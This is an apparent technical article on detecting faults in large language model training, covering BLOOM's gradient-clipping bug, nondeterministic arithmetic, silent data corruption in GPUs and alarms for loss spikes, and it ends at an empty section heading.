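In 2022, Hugging Face and its partners trained BLOOM, a language model with 176 billion parameters, on 384 GPUs. During the run, an optimizer error made copies of the same weights diverge, but the loss looked normal.

The run used tensor parallelism, which splits the large weight matrices across a group of GPUs. LayerNorm weights, which rescale activations and make up less than 1% of the model, are too small to be worth splitting, so each GPU in a group keeps its own copy. The copies should receive identical updates. But the optimizer, newly written for training in BF16, clipped the gradients of these copied layers only on the first GPU in each group. With a gradient norm of 2.0 and a limit of 1.0, the first GPU would use half the gradient the others did.

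Each GPU kept using its own copy of the LayerNorm weights in the forward pass, and the neighbouring matrices presumably adapted to that copy, so the split model could keep learning. The damage appears when the pieces are merged into one checkpoint, which can hold only one version of each LayerNorm weight. Hugging Face's *The Technology Behind BLOOM Training* presents the loss curve as evidence that training in BF16 went relatively smoothly.

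The engineers discovered the error after 10 days, while looking into another problem. For the repair, the paper gives 9 days in one place and 12 in another, while the slides for the talk by Jiang and colleagues give 4. To estimate the damage, the team trained a small language model with the same bug. Merging its copies raised the test loss by 2.7% after 2,000 steps and by 4.7% after 4,000. These two measurements show that the damage can grow, but not how much BLOOM itself would have lost.

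Jiang and colleagues say only that loss and accuracy looked normal in the original run. The evidence about the gradient norm comes from their reproduction of the bug, where automatic detectors for spikes, trends and outliers in the loss, accuracy and gradient norm all missed it. The gradient norm could plausibly look normal because it was computed before clipping, so the clipping bug could affect it only later, through a slow drift in less than 1% of the weights.

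### TrainCheck: looking for broken rules

Jiang and colleagues built TrainCheck, a tool that checks whether a run breaks rules that should always hold. For example, all copies of a weight must be equal, and calling the optimizer must change the parameters. Training software changes too often for engineers to write all the rules by hand, so the tool infers them from short runs of working programs.

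The tool records function calls and the state of the model and optimizer, saving only a hash of each tensor (a short number calculated from its contents). It then tests five types of relation on these records. For each relation, it looks for a condition that separates the cases where the relation holds from those where it fails, and discards the relation if it finds none. For example, most parameters differ between the GPUs of a tensor-parallel group, but those that the software marks as "not split" are equal. A run on two GPUs was enough for the tool to infer this rule.

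The team reproduced 20 real errors, and TrainCheck detected 18 of them, each within one step of the fault taking effect. In the BLOOM reproduction, clipping began in the second step and the tool reported unequal copies in the third. The detectors based on loss, accuracy and gradient norm found only two of the 20 errors, both in models that had stopped learning. TrainCheck missed a miscalculated number of training steps and a bug in saving checkpoints, because it doesn't track the variables involved.

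On programs without known bugs, the false-alarm rate was below 2% with rules from five or six example programs, and below 5% with rules from two or three. This rate appears to be the share of rules that raise a false alarm. Six programs can yield about 3,000 rules, so 2% would be 60 false alarms. The team reduced the set to 100 rules for practical use. When the team applied rules from one type of task to other types, the rate was noticeably higher only for rules from convolutional networks, a common design for images, where it rose from 0.65% to 2.62%. But in one case involving a real bug, rules from a single program for a different type of network produced 100 alarms, 48 of them irrelevant.

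Checking 100 rules usually slowed training by less than 2%, although toy programs with very short steps took up to 1.6 times as long. The tests ran on servers with at most eight GPUs, so they don't show how much checking would slow a run with thousands. The tool also interferes with compilation and can't analyze what happens inside routines such as FlashAttention.

### Why identical runs log different numbers

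Copies of a weight within one run should match exactly. Two runs with the same code, data and random seed often don't match, because the sum of floating-point numbers depends on the order in which they are added. In BF16, (256 + 1) + 1 gives 256, since rounding removes each 1, but 256 + (1 + 1) gives 258. In FP32, rounding changes the result of a single addition by at most about 6 × 10⁻⁸ of its value. A GPU adds numbers in thousands of parallel threads, and in some routines the order depends on which thread finishes first. The order in which ranks combine their gradients can also vary. Each difference changes the parameters slightly, and the runs gradually move apart.

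Kirouane (2026), in *Does the Mixer Matter?*, trained a model with 114 million parameters twice from each of three seeds, once with the software's deterministic mode on and once with it off. The average validation loss differed between the two modes by 0.0002 on Greek text and 0.0016 on English text. The standard deviation between seeds was 0.004 to 0.006, so the mode mattered much less than the initial weights and the choice of data. These are averages over three runs, and individual pairs may differ by more. Kirouane also found that forcing a fixed order of additions when running the finished models changed the most likely next token in 1.4% to 2.8% of cases. Such differences also matter in reinforcement learning, where one program samples the text and another trains on it.

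A gap of 0.001 between two final losses is therefore weak evidence of a bug, yet a real bug can initially change the loss by far less. ByteDance was training a model that processes images and text on about a thousand GPUs when a routine for the gradients of the token embeddings began to corrupt a few rows. The routine had a race condition, so its result depended on the timing of its threads. The loss first differed from that of a correct run at step 3,081, by 0.00001, and the gradient norm differed by 0.0000016. Engineers spent five days repeating runs and swapping routines without finding the cause. Zhou and colleagues report that an alarm on the gradient norm started the search, though they describe the gradient norm as clean in their summary of the case.

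Comparing tensors inside the network across two runs locates a fault more precisely than comparing losses, but the engineer must decide how large a difference to ignore. A tolerance wide enough for rounding may also hide a few corrupted rows. *OpGuard*, the debugging system that ByteDance now uses, removes most of the harmless differences by fixing the random seeds, the data order, the library routines and the order in which ranks combine values. It then treats even a one-bit difference as a possible fault. It doesn't control thread timing, because a correct routine should give the same result whatever the timing. *OpGuard* hashes the inputs and outputs of the model's main operations in both runs and reports the first operation where the hashes differ.

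In all 20 production failures that the team studied, the system pointed to either the faulty operation or the first one to use its output. With the determinism controls off and a tolerance of 0.00001, it pointed to the same operation in only 10 cases. Raising the tolerance to 0.001 reduced this to 7. When the team used a recording method that made the GPUs wait for each reading, they could no longer reproduce four of the bugs because the waiting changed the timing.

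The reported time savings are less impressive than they look. For the embedding bug, Zhou and colleagues compare five days of manual work with 15 minutes. The five days are counted from when somebody opened a ticket. The 15 minutes is an engineer's estimate of the time needed to read and confirm the result, and it excludes the two runs that produced the data.

Exact comparison also requires both runs to do the same arithmetic. A different number of chips or a new attention routine usually changes the order of additions, so two correct versions may differ from the first step.

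### A procedure for testing the log

The easiest check to start with is a known-answer test, in which the engineer feeds the logging code values for which the right answer is easy to calculate by hand. Many wrong answers point to a specific mistake.

| Test input | Correct entry | Wrong entry and likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Microbatches of 100 and 900 tokens with losses 4.0 and 2.0 | 2.2 | 3.0: equal weighting |
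| Gradient slices with norms 3 and 4 on two ranks, clipping limit 1.0 | 5 | 7: norms added directly; 3 or 4: one rank only; 1: logged after clipping |
| The same slices, plus a layer with norm 12 copied on both ranks | 13 | 17.7: copied layer counted twice |
| Mean of 4,096 values of 1.0 | 1 | 0.06: values added one at a time in BF16 |
| Largest activation of 100 on the last rank and 1 on all others | 100 | 1: one rank only |
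| Stop at step 180 and resume from step 100 | Steps 101 to 180 twice, with different restart numbers | Each step once: old values overwritten |

The ranks need different test values. If they all hold the same number, the mean, the maximum and the value on any one rank are identical, so the test can't detect a missing reduction.

The loss calculation as a whole can also be checked against a known answer. If the output layer contains only zeros, the network gives every token the same probability, and the loss must equal the natural logarithm of the vocabulary size, which is 12.43 for K2-Horizon's 250,624 entries. This test can't detect microbatches that are weighted incorrectly, because every token has the same loss.

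To test how the parts work together, the engineer compares the distributed software with a single-chip reference. The test model must fit on one chip and still contain every type of layer. The engineer trains it twice from the same starting parameters and on the same batches, once on one chip without microbatches and once with all the splitting of the real run. Using FP32 for both runs keeps rounding differences small, so bugs are easier to see.

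The first value that disagrees narrows the search. If the loss already differs at the first step, the mistake is in the forward pass or the averaging. If the loss agrees but the gradient norm doesn't, the mistake is in the backward pass, the reduction or the norm calculation. If both agree and the loss differs at the second step, the optimizer is the most likely cause. The size of the error can also help. With eight ranks, a norm that is eight times too large suggests that the code adds gradients it should average. A norm that is √8 ≈ 2.8 times too large suggests that it counts the eight copies of each parameter as separate parameters.

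The comparison has to include rare events. The BLOOM bug had no effect until a gradient exceeded the clipping limit, so a short test with small gradients would have missed it. Setting a very low limit in the test forces clipping at every step. The test should also include a restart and sequences of unequal length. To catch errors in how training is split across devices, *TrainVerify* (Lu, Miao and colleagues, 2025) instead checks the parallel version against the model's logical specification.

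Once the two versions agree, the log of the distributed run can serve as a baseline. After every code update, the engineer can repeat a short run with deterministic settings and check that the loss and gradient norm match the baseline exactly. An exact match shows that these numbers haven't changed, but it doesn't rule out an error already in the baseline. A faster routine that adds numbers in a different order can fail the test even if it is correct. The engineer then has to repeat the comparison with the single-chip reference.

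Some bugs appear only at full scale, so the main run should also compare its weight copies. Each rank computes an integer checksum from the bits of every replicated weight tensor. A reduction then finds the largest and smallest checksum for each tensor, and the two must be equal. Comparing norms isn't enough, because a difference of 10⁻⁸ in one weight can vanish when the software rounds the norm. With a check every 100 steps, BLOOM's engineers could have noticed the drift within 100 steps instead of after 10 days. A faulty chip can also make the copies differ. The check misses errors that affect all copies alike, such as the gradient-accumulation error.

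The last test is to introduce a fault deliberately, in a short branch of the run that will be discarded. The engineer writes down beforehand which readings should change and by how much. Turning off clipping for one copy of a normalization layer, for example, should trigger the equality check at its next reading. Doubling the gradient on one of 1,024 ranks is harder to detect. If the ranks have similar gradients, the global norm rises by only 0.1%, well within its normal variation, while that rank's own norm, measured before the reduction, doubles. An engineer who logs only the global norm could therefore miss such a fault in the main run.

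## Detecting hardware that silently computes wrong results

A defective chip sometimes returns a wrong value without raising an error, which engineers call silent data corruption. This can make a run go wrong even when its code is correct. Software bugs cause the same symptoms, so teams usually suspect the code first. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a case at ByteDance in which engineers started ten runs from the same checkpoint, and the loss spiked in six of them at different steps. A bug would normally cause spikes at a consistent point, so the engineers took the affected servers offline and confirmed that a GPU was defective.

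### How a chip returns a wrong value

Chips protect their memory with error-correcting codes, which store extra bits with each value so that the hardware can repair a flipped bit. These codes don't check arithmetic, so if a multiplier returns 54 instead of 50, the memory stores 54 as a valid number.

The size of the error depends on which bit is wrong. In BF16, flipping the lowest mantissa bit of 0.5 gives 0.504, while flipping the highest exponent bit gives 1.7 × 10³⁸.

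Faults that silently corrupt results are often intermittent. In *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (2026), Lei, Zheng and colleagues ran the same small training program 50 times on a GPU with a known fault, and the loss differed in only one run. They traced another fault to a single matrix unit; the ordinary arithmetic circuits beside it gave correct results for the same inputs.

Zheng and colleagues studied 23 defective GPUs from ByteDance's clusters. Some made errors only for inputs in a certain range. Temperatures, clock speeds and counts of memory errors looked the same as on healthy GPUs. Only a quarter of the faults appeared in tests before deployment, and 40% appeared after about a year of use. The manufacturer's analysis suggests that heavy use gradually changes the electrical resistance of the circuits. A GPU that passes its acceptance test can therefore become defective during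 a run.

### Reported rates

Meta attributed six unplanned interruptions in a 54-day snapshot of Llama 3 training to silent data corruption, and Google estimated that one such event occurred every one to two weeks during Gemini training. Ma, Pei and colleagues cite both figures, which are more than two years old, in *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025). Llama 3 trained on 16,384 GPUs, according to *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025), so Meta's count amounts to about one interruption per 3.5 million GPU-hours.

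The newest rate comes from Lei and colleagues, whose detection system ran on ByteDance's training jobs for 35 million GPU-hours. It found 18 incidents on 13 GPUs, or one per 1.9 million GPU-hours. At that rate, a run on 10,000 GPUs would have an incident about every 8 days, and a run on 1,024 GPUs about every 79 days. The rate fell as engineers removed faulty GPUs, from 13 incidents in the first half of the period to 5 in the second.

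Only 3 of the 18 incidents caused a visible failure, such as a NaN loss. Meta's figure covers only faults that interrupted the run, so it may leave out many silent ones.

### How a small error disappears in the average

Suppose 1,000 ranks each compute a gradient with a norm of 3. Averaging cancels much of the noise, and the global norm is 0.3. A defective chip on one rank adds an error of norm 0.3 to that rank's gradient, or 10% of the gradient's norm. Averaging divides this error by 1,000, so the average gradient shifts by 0.0003. If the error is at right angles to the average gradient, the global norm rises from 0.3 to 0.30000015. Ordinary differences between batches change the norm by far more than that.

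Averaging protects only against small errors. If a single value on one rank overflows to infinity, the average is infinite on every rank.

Ma and colleagues measured the size of real errors using 15 servers that had failed a cloud provider's stress tests. They paired each one with a healthy server and trained the same model on both, using a compiler that fixes the order of all operations. Healthy servers then produce bit-identical results, so any difference comes from the defect. The team copied the healthy server's parameters to the faulty one after every update to isolate the error of a single step.

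The worst gradient error on any server was 5.1% of the true gradient norm, and the median across the 15 servers was 0.8%. Each model ran entirely on one faulty server, so averaging that server's gradients with those from many healthy servers would shrink these errors.

In a second experiment, the team let the errors accumulate. The pretraining loss looked identical on all servers, but the parameters drifted from those of the healthy runs. They drifted at similar speeds on most servers, even though some made errors millions of times more often than others. This suggests that training amplifies any small difference, as it does with harmless rounding differences, so the drift alone isn't evidence of damage.

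The harm was clearer in fine-tuning. On most servers, the fine-tuned models differed from the one trained on healthy hardware no more than a model trained with a different data order did. But on one server, the loss spiked near the end of training on a set of reading questions, and the final model answered none of them correctly, compared with 91% for the model trained on healthy hardware. The same server produced normal models for two other tasks. This fits the finding in *Connecting the Impact of Silent Data Corruption With Different Training Characteristics* that the harm correlates strongly with training stability.

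### Injecting faults into matrix multiplications

Real faults are rare and hard to control, so two studies from 2026 introduced faults deliberately. In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) flipped bits in the inputs of matrix-multiply instructions on a single GPU. They trained Llama-style models with 60 million, 350 million and 1.3 billion parameters.

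In the smallest model, only flips in exponent bits had a measurable effect on the loss. The signals that moved depended on where the fault occurred:

- Faults in the backward pass could raise the gradient norm from about 2 to between 100 and 10¹⁹, and sometimes to infinity.
- Faults in the routine that appears to compute the attention logits raised the largest logit to between 3,000 and 3 × 10²⁰, while the gradient norm stayed normal.
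- Some other faults in the forward pass caused small loss spikes that disappeared at once and looked like ordinary ones.

An infinite gradient norm also interferes with clipping. The software multiplies the gradient by the clipping limit divided by the norm, and an infinite norm makes this factor zero. If all the gradient's entries are still finite, the whole gradient becomes zero, and the optimizer uses only its running average of past gradients. In a large run, one faulty chip could therefore waste the work of all the others on that step. The log would show an infinite norm before clipping and a norm of zero after it.

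To detect wrong results, Altenbernd and colleagues calculate the root-mean-square update of each parameter group and track the largest. The software raises an alarm when this value changes by more than a threshold, which is 20 times its average change during warm-up divided by the square root of the rise in the gradient norm. The threshold is therefore twice the average change when the norm rises by 100, and 200 times the average when it rises by 0.01. After an alarm, the software repeats the step before continuing.

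The team tested this over 10,000 steps, with a fault about once every 100 steps. Repeating the flagged steps brought the loss back to that of a healthy run:

| Parameters | Loss without faults | With faults | With faults and repeated steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 million | 3.50 | 3.61 | 3.50 |
| 350 million | 3.25 | 3.37 | 3.25 |
| 1.3 billion | 3.26 | 3.34 | 3.26 |

Detection slowed training by about 1% and raised no false alarms in the healthy runs. However, the test favored the detector, because the team chose the two backward-pass routines where faults did the most harm and switched the fault off whenever a step was repeated. The detector also misses any fault that distorts the update without raising the gradient norm, because the formula sets an infinite threshold when the norm doesn't rise.

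### The largest deviation need not do the most harm

In *TrainSDC*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared faults in different parts of the network. They corrupted 100,000 values at a time, in 1% of steps, in two models with 124 and 135 million parameters. They recorded the largest rise in the loss during training and the rise that remained at the end.

Faults in the feed-forward blocks and in the value vectors (the content that attention passes between tokens) caused the largest immediate jumps in the loss, but most of this effect faded. Faults in the queries and keys barely changed the loss at first but caused the largest increase at the end.

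The structure of attention helps explain this. A wrong query makes a token attend to the wrong parts of the text. The output is still a weighted average of ordinary value vectors, so its size looks normal, but the model learns from the wrong connections. A corrupted value vector can be enormous, which makes it much easier to notice. The location mattered less for faults in the backward pass.

Altenbernd and colleagues found that faults in the forward pass had little effect on later learning, which seems to contradict this. One possible reason is that they compared the loss with the variation between random seeds, about 0.006, while Xia and colleagues compared it with repeated healthy runs, whose final losses differed by less than 0.0005. The lasting damage could be real but too small to detect with the first comparison. It is also unclear how long the damage lasts, since the runs in *TrainSDC*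 continued for less than 1,000 steps after the faults began.

Xia and colleagues propose a protection with three parts. It computes all queries and keys twice and compares short fingerprints of the results. It also compares across ranks how much selected layers amplify their input, and repeats the step if one rank stands out. Finally, it uses loss scaling with a factor of 2¹⁵, as in FP16 training.

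The scaling here is meant to make bit flips less harmful. In BF16, a gradient of 2⁻²⁰, about one millionth, has the exponent bits 01101011. Flipping the fourth bit from the left multiplies the gradient by 65,536. After scaling, the exponent bits are 01111010, and the same flip divides the gradient by 65,536, which does much less damage than making it far too large.

The team tested the full method on models with 0.6 and 1 billion parameters, trained from scratch on six GPUs. With 10 corrupted values per injection, the method reduced the increase in final loss from about 0.02 to almost zero. With 100,000 corrupted values per injection, unprotected training broke down, while protected runs ended within 0.001 of the loss reached without injected errors. The method slowed training by 1.7% on the larger model and 6.8% on the smaller one.

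Loss scaling provided most of the benefit in the 10-value test, reducing the increase to between 0.0003 and 0.001 on its own. The comparison between ranks is much weaker. In a separate test with 10 corrupted values, it detected 17 of 48 faults in one model and 7 of 48 in the other. As in the other injection study, the repeated steps ran without the fault.

### What injected faults may miss

Repeating a step works well if the fault is gone the second time. But all the faults that Lei and colleagues detected came from lasting defects and recurred on the same GPUs, seconds to days later. Repeating a step on the same GPU may therefore give another wrong result, and even if the result is correct, the defective GPU remains in the run. If the GPU gives exactly the same wrong result both times, comparing the two won't reveal the fault.

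Real faults also occur in more places. Zheng and colleagues found that matrix multiplication was the first operation to show an error in only 17% of the GPUs they studied. Others first failed in attention, normalization or the routines that send tokens to experts. Some faults corrupted an index or a count and crashed the program later, at a correct line of code. One GPU made errors of less than 0.001, much subtler than a flipped exponent bit.

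Real faults can depend on the chip's load, unlike injected faults, which occur on schedule, so a detector that slows the chip down may hide the fault it is meant to find. When Zheng and colleagues added detailed monitoring to two defective GPUs, the GPUs' error rates fell. Ma and colleagues found that one server made errors at every step under light monitoring but only rarely when they compared every block's output.

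Studies of real faults have their own bias, because they include only detected defects. The servers in the 2025 study had all failed stress tests, and Zheng and colleagues report that such tests miss more than 60% of defective GPUs.

### Comparing the defences

Watching the loss and the gradient norm takes almost no extra compute, but in Zheng and colleagues' evaluation it caught only 25% of the confirmed defective GPUs. In tests with injected faults, the loss caught 16% and the gradient norm 17%, and detection took more than 100 steps on average. Neither signal shows which GPU is at fault. Spike detectors have the same limits because they use the same curves.

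The update-size detector is more sensitive, but it did less well when Xia and colleagues tested it. With 10 corrupted values, it removed less than half of the lasting damage and slowed training by 11% to 12%. This slowdown may exceed the original 1% partly because their training steps were much shorter.

Comparing copies of the same weights across ranks would have exposed the bug in BLOOM, and it also catches a chip that makes a mistake while updating its own copy. It can't catch an error in the forward or backward pass, because the reduction averages the gradients and gives every rank the same corrupted result. Logging each rank's gradient norm before the reduction can catch such an error and identify the rank, but only if the error is large.

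Checking selected computations can find much smaller errors. One method calculates the row sums of a matrix product AB twice, once by adding up each row of the result and once by multiplying A by the row sums of B. If A has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8), both calculations give 41 and 93. If the chip returns 54 instead of 50 for the last entry of AB, the first calculation gives 97 instead of 93, and the two no longer match.

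Rounding makes it harder to detect faults with these checksums in practice. Ma and colleagues couldn't do so reliably. Lei and colleagues found that BF16 rounding hides small errors, and that adding up the results in FP32, before the chip rounds them, makes the check about 10,000 times more sensitive. Altenbernd and colleagues suggest that Ma and colleagues' checks failed because the faults were outside the matrix units. Both explanations may be partly right.

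Lei and colleagues' system also compares results that training already computes twice. When the software recomputes activations in the backward pass, they should match the originals bit for bit. These comparisons found 12 of the 18 incidents. The whole system slowed training by only 0.86%, because it applied the checksums to a sample of operations. It missed at least one faulty GPU, whose error occurred in a part of the model that the system didn't check.

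Running everything twice on different chips gives the best coverage, but it roughly doubles the compute. Ma and colleagues suggest a version that uses less compute, with one spare rank repeating the work of a different rank at each step. With 1,000 ranks, this adds 0.1% to the compute but checks each rank only once every 1,000 steps. If a defective chip makes an error in 1 step out of 100, the spare rank would need about 100,000 steps on average to catch it.

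ByteDance duplicates work only after something looks wrong. Zheng and colleagues' system splits the cluster in half, runs both halves from the last checkpoint on the same data, and compares fingerprints of the values that pass between groups of layers. It finds the suspicious group of GPUs in fewer than 100 steps, and training resumes without that group within an hour. The system identified all the confirmed defective GPUs, but that result excludes defects nobody confirmed. In tests with injected faults, it found 91% of them.

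| Defence | Added time or compute | Main blind spots |
|---|---|---|
| Loss and gradient norm | Almost none | Small errors; which chip is at fault |
| Update size, then repeating the step | 1% in Altenbernd and colleagues; 11–12% in Xia and colleagues | Faults that don't lengthen the gradient; faults that recur |
| Checks on selected computations | 0.86% in Lei and colleagues | Operations that are unchecked or not sampled |
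| One spare rank | 0.1% with 1,000 ranks | Rare errors, for a long time |
| Replay on two halves of the cluster | Less than 4% during the replay, plus up to an hour of lost training | Faults that raise no alarm or don't recur |
| Running everything twice | About 100% | The same error in both copies |

Checks that require bit-for-bit agreement work only if the training is deterministic. Zheng and colleagues had to rewrite some routines to make their training deterministic, but they measured less than 0.01% difference in step time. For a run on thousands of GPUs, the best trade-off seems to be checking selected computations continuously and replaying after an alarm. At ByteDance's rate, a run on a few hundred GPUs would have an incident only once every several months, so logging each rank's gradient norm and keeping the ability to replay may be enough.

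## Setting alarms for unstable training and testing their warning time

Replaying a run after an alarm, as ByteDance does to find faulty GPUs, works only if the alarm fires at the right moments. Most alarms monitor the loss, since a sudden rise is the most visible sign of unstable training. But the instability begins before the loss rises, so researchers have also looked for quantities that change earlier.

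### A score for loss spikes

A rise of 0.1 in the loss may be alarming in one run and ordinary in another. *K2-Horizon* therefore uses a score from the team's previous report, *K2-V2*, which compares each loss with the run's own recent fluctuation:

z = (y − m) / (1.4826 · MAD)

Here y is the loss at the current step, and m is the median loss over a trailing window covering 1% of the run. MAD, the median absolute deviation, is the median distance between the losses in the window and m. The factor 1.4826 converts the MAD to a standard deviation if the fluctuations follow a normal distribution. A spike episode begins when z exceeds 5 and ends once z has stayed below 2 for three steps in a row.

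In one spike in the 375-billion-parameter flagship model, the loss reached 1.07 for a single step against a baseline of 0.89, giving a score of about 15. The usual fluctuation was therefore about (1.07 − 0.89)/15 = 0.012, and any loss above about 0.95, which corresponds to a score of 5, would have counted as a spike. If the fluctuations were normally distributed, chance alone would push the score above 5 only about once in 3.5 million steps.

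A score based on the median and MAD can detect a loss spike even when an earlier spike is still in the window. In a run of 210,000 steps, the window covers 2,100 steps. Suppose 150 of them have a loss of 3. The mean rises to 1.04 and the standard deviation to 0.54, so a loss of 1.07 is well within one standard deviation of the mean. The median and MAD hardly change, so the same loss still scores about 14.

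The score can't detect a slow divergence, because the median rises along with the loss. If the loss climbs by 0.1 over 50,000 steps, the median lags by only about 0.002, which gives a score of 0.2. A change of data can raise the score without any divergence. When the flagship's loss went from 0.88 to 1.10 between its two phases, a detector that kept its old window would have given a score of about 18.

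Short windows may also cause false alarms. The third stage of the flagship's mid-training had seven spike episodes in 3,500 steps, all with scores between 5.0 and 5.8. If the window was 1% of that stage, it held only 35 loss values, too few to estimate the usual fluctuation reliably.

### The monitor that restarts the run

The K2 team used the score to analyze finished runs. During training, a simpler program read the last 35 minutes of losses every 30 minutes. The five-minute overlap kept it from missing a spike that straddled two readings. It applied two tests to the flagship's loss:

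| Test | Steps in a row | Every loss above | Largest loss above | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 5 | 0.95 | 0.99 | Notify an engineer |
| Restart | 10 | 0.97 | 1.2 | Resume from the last checkpoint before the rise |

The single step at 1.07 would have triggered neither test. Half of the phase-1 episodes that remained in the final run lasted four steps or fewer, which is also too short to trigger either test. The tests ignore short episodes deliberately, because a restart wastes more training than a harmless one-step spike does.

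The thresholds are absolute losses, so engineers have to retune them when the loss level shifts. At the start of phase 2, with an average loss of 1.10, the alert in the table would have fired constantly, and one noisy step above 1.2 would have caused a restart. By the end of mid-training the average loss was 0.41, so the loss would have had to more than double to trigger anything. A monitor based on the spike score would adapt to gradual changes, and it could run live because the score needs only past losses. Engineers would still have to reset it whenever the data mix changed.

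Reading the loss every half hour also limits how quickly the monitor can respond. In one phase-1 episode, the loss began to rise at step 84,114, went from 0.9 to 5.4 and stayed above 2 for 151 steps. That branch of the run continued until step 84,547, 433 steps after the rise began. The team then resumed from step 82,001, and the loss did not spike over the same steps.

### How much warning the gradient norm gives

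If the gradient norm rose before a spike, engineers would have time to act. The K2 team tested whether it does by modeling the probability that a spike begins at a given step from the gradient norm in the steps before it. The model also accounted for the number of recent spikes and the time since the last spike or restart.

For each standard deviation that the logarithm of the norm was elevated over the last ten steps, the odds of a spike were 1.9 times higher in phase 1 and 1.8 times higher in phase 2. Including the norm from 11 to 100 steps earlier didn't measurably improve the prediction. The team doesn't treat even the ten-step rise as an independent warning, because it may already be part of the spike.

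Spikes are so rare that even nearly doubled odds would leave almost all alarms false. The following calculation is an illustration, not a result from *K2-Horizon*. Phase 1 had 83 episodes in the 210,000 steps that led to the final model, or one per 2,530 steps. A rise of two standard deviations multiplies the odds by 1.9² = 3.6, so a spike would begin at about one in 700 such steps, and alarms at the other 699 would be false.

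If the logarithm of the norm is normally distributed, it would be at least two standard deviations above its average at about 4,800 steps in phase 1. Alarms at those steps would precede only about 7 of the 83 spikes. Grouping neighboring alarms in tens would still leave 480 alarms for 7 spikes. If each of those 480 alarms triggered a restart that lost half a checkpoint interval, or 125 steps, the run would lose 60,000 steps.

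Phase 1 has 267 episodes if we include the spikes on branches that the team later discarded. Even if all 267 had occurred within 210,000 steps, only about one alarm in 220 would be right, so the conclusion doesn't change. A gradient-norm alarm could still be useful for triggering an action that uses few resources, such as keeping the last few steps of detailed readings in memory.

### Spikes that recur at the same step

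The team normally responded to a spike by resuming from the latest checkpoint, which lost at most 250 steps. Resuming doesn't always prevent another spike. Near step 199,555 of phase 1, the loss jumped from about 0.9 to about 18, and the run resumed from step 199,500. Five of the six replays that got far enough spiked again, all between steps 199,538 and 199,542. A defective GPU would more likely have caused spikes at scattered steps, as one did in the ByteDance case.

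Engineers then went back to step 196,000. The replay from there passed the critical point without a spike, and so did four later runs resumed from step 199,500. If the replays used the same batches, the batches alone can't explain the spike, and the parameters and optimizer state stored in the old checkpoint must have made the model vulnerable to them.

Spikes recurred near steps 199,860, 199,900 and 200,520. At the last of these, the run resumed from the checkpoint at step 200,500 more than forty times, and it got past this stretch only after a rollback to step 200,000. The team deliberately set no limit on such repeats in the monitor, because repeated failures at one step show an engineer that the checkpoint needs attention. An alert after the third failure would serve the same purpose with fewer wasted restarts.

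Across both phases, the team rolled the flagship back to a checkpoint before the latest one 40 times, and 35 of these rollbacks followed a spike episode.

### What the final loss curve leaves out

A run that resumes from old checkpoints has two histories. The accepted trajectory is the chain of steps that led to the final model. The discarded branches contain the steps that the run later replaced. A published loss curve often shows only the accepted trajectory, but *K2-Horizon* counts spikes on both:

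| Run | Steps | Accepted episodes | Discarded episodes | Share discarded | Rollbacks per 100,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9B | 600,000 | 65 | 2 | 3% | 0.5 |
| 3.7B | 1,100,000 | 225 | 1 | 0.4% | 0.1 |
| 7B | 1,100,000 | 403 | 106 | 21% | 3.9 |
| 32B | 1,100,000 | 100 | 5 | 5% | 1.2 |
| 36B | 1,100,000 | 30 | 3 | 9% | 0.5 |
| 375B, phase 1 | 210,000 | 83 | 184 | 69% | 13.8 |
| 375B, phase 2 | 240,000 | 71 | 38 | 35% | 4.6 |

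On the accepted trajectory, the 7B model and phase 1 of the flagship look about equally unstable, with 37 and 40 episodes per 100,000 steps. Counting the discarded branches raises these figures to 46 and 127. The flagship's final curve looks much calmer than its training was because engineers removed many of the worst stretches.

The 184 discarded episodes include repeats, however, because a spike that recurs in a replay counts again. The stretch around step 200,500 may account for a good part of the total. The total is therefore a better measure of how much trouble the engineers had than of how many separate causes there were.

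The timing of spikes also matters for setting alarms. In *K2-V2*, the vast majority of spikes occurred in the first 40% of training. In the newer runs that held the learning rate at its peak, the share was between 43% and 67%, compared with the 40% expected if spikes were spread evenly. The 0.9B model, whose learning rate decayed as in *K2-V2*, had 91% of its spike episodes in the first 40%. The team suspects that a constant learning rate lets spikes continue. The comparison isn't a controlled test, since the 0.9B model also differs in size and vocabulary, but it is a good reason not to relax the alarms halfway through a run that keeps its learning rate high.

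### Spectral Alignment

Qiu and colleagues claim that a quantity they call Spectral Alignment gives a much earlier warning. For each input vector to a layer, they calculate the cosine of the angle between that vector and the direction the layer's weight matrix amplifies most. In a healthy layer, the cosine is positive for some inputs and negative for others. If nearly all the values have the same sign, the layer is treating different inputs alike.

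They argue that this one-sidedness reinforces itself. Updates strengthen the dominant direction, the matrix amplifies its inputs more, and the activations and gradients grow until the loss explodes. Their proof covers a simple network without attention or normalization, trained with plain gradient descent, so their argument depends on experiments for language models.

The first experiment trained a 12-layer GPT-2 model with FlashAttention and BF16, a combination known to cause problems. The loss exploded around step 11,000. In the second layer's key matrix, the average alignment had fallen below −0.2 by step 6,671, about 4,300 steps earlier, while in a stable run it stayed near zero. In the second experiment, a Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters failed around step 647 because its learning rate was five times that of the stable run. Its alignment had reached about −0.2 by step 76, 571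 steps before the failure.

The gradients gave no such warning. In the GPT-2 model, the spectral norm of the key matrix's gradient fell from 0.08 to 0.01 as the fault developed. In the Qwen model, the gradient of the affected matrix looked the same in the stable and unstable runs.

These lead times are probably too optimistic for a live run. Qiu and colleagues chose which layer to examine after seeing an abnormal weight norm there. An engineer who doesn't know where the problem will occur has to watch every matrix. With 300 matrices and a false-alarm rate of 0.1% for each, 26% of readings would contain at least one false alarm if the errors were independent. The advantage over other indicators is also smaller than the paper suggests. In the GPT-2 run, the weight norm was visibly abnormal by about step 8,000, so Spectral Alignment was roughly 1,300 steps ahead of it rather than the paper's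 "thousands".

The larger gap in the evidence is the lack of a false-alarm rate, since each experiment compares only one stable run with one unstable run. In the Qwen experiment, the one-sided alignment could be a sign of the high learning rate itself. Testing this would take several runs at that learning rate, including some that remain stable.

Trying this quantity takes little compute, since a few rounds of power iteration on a weight matrix are enough to find its dominant direction. Power iteration can return either that direction or its exact opposite, which would make the average flip between readings, so the log should record the share of inputs with the more common sign.

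### Adam's second moment as cause and warning

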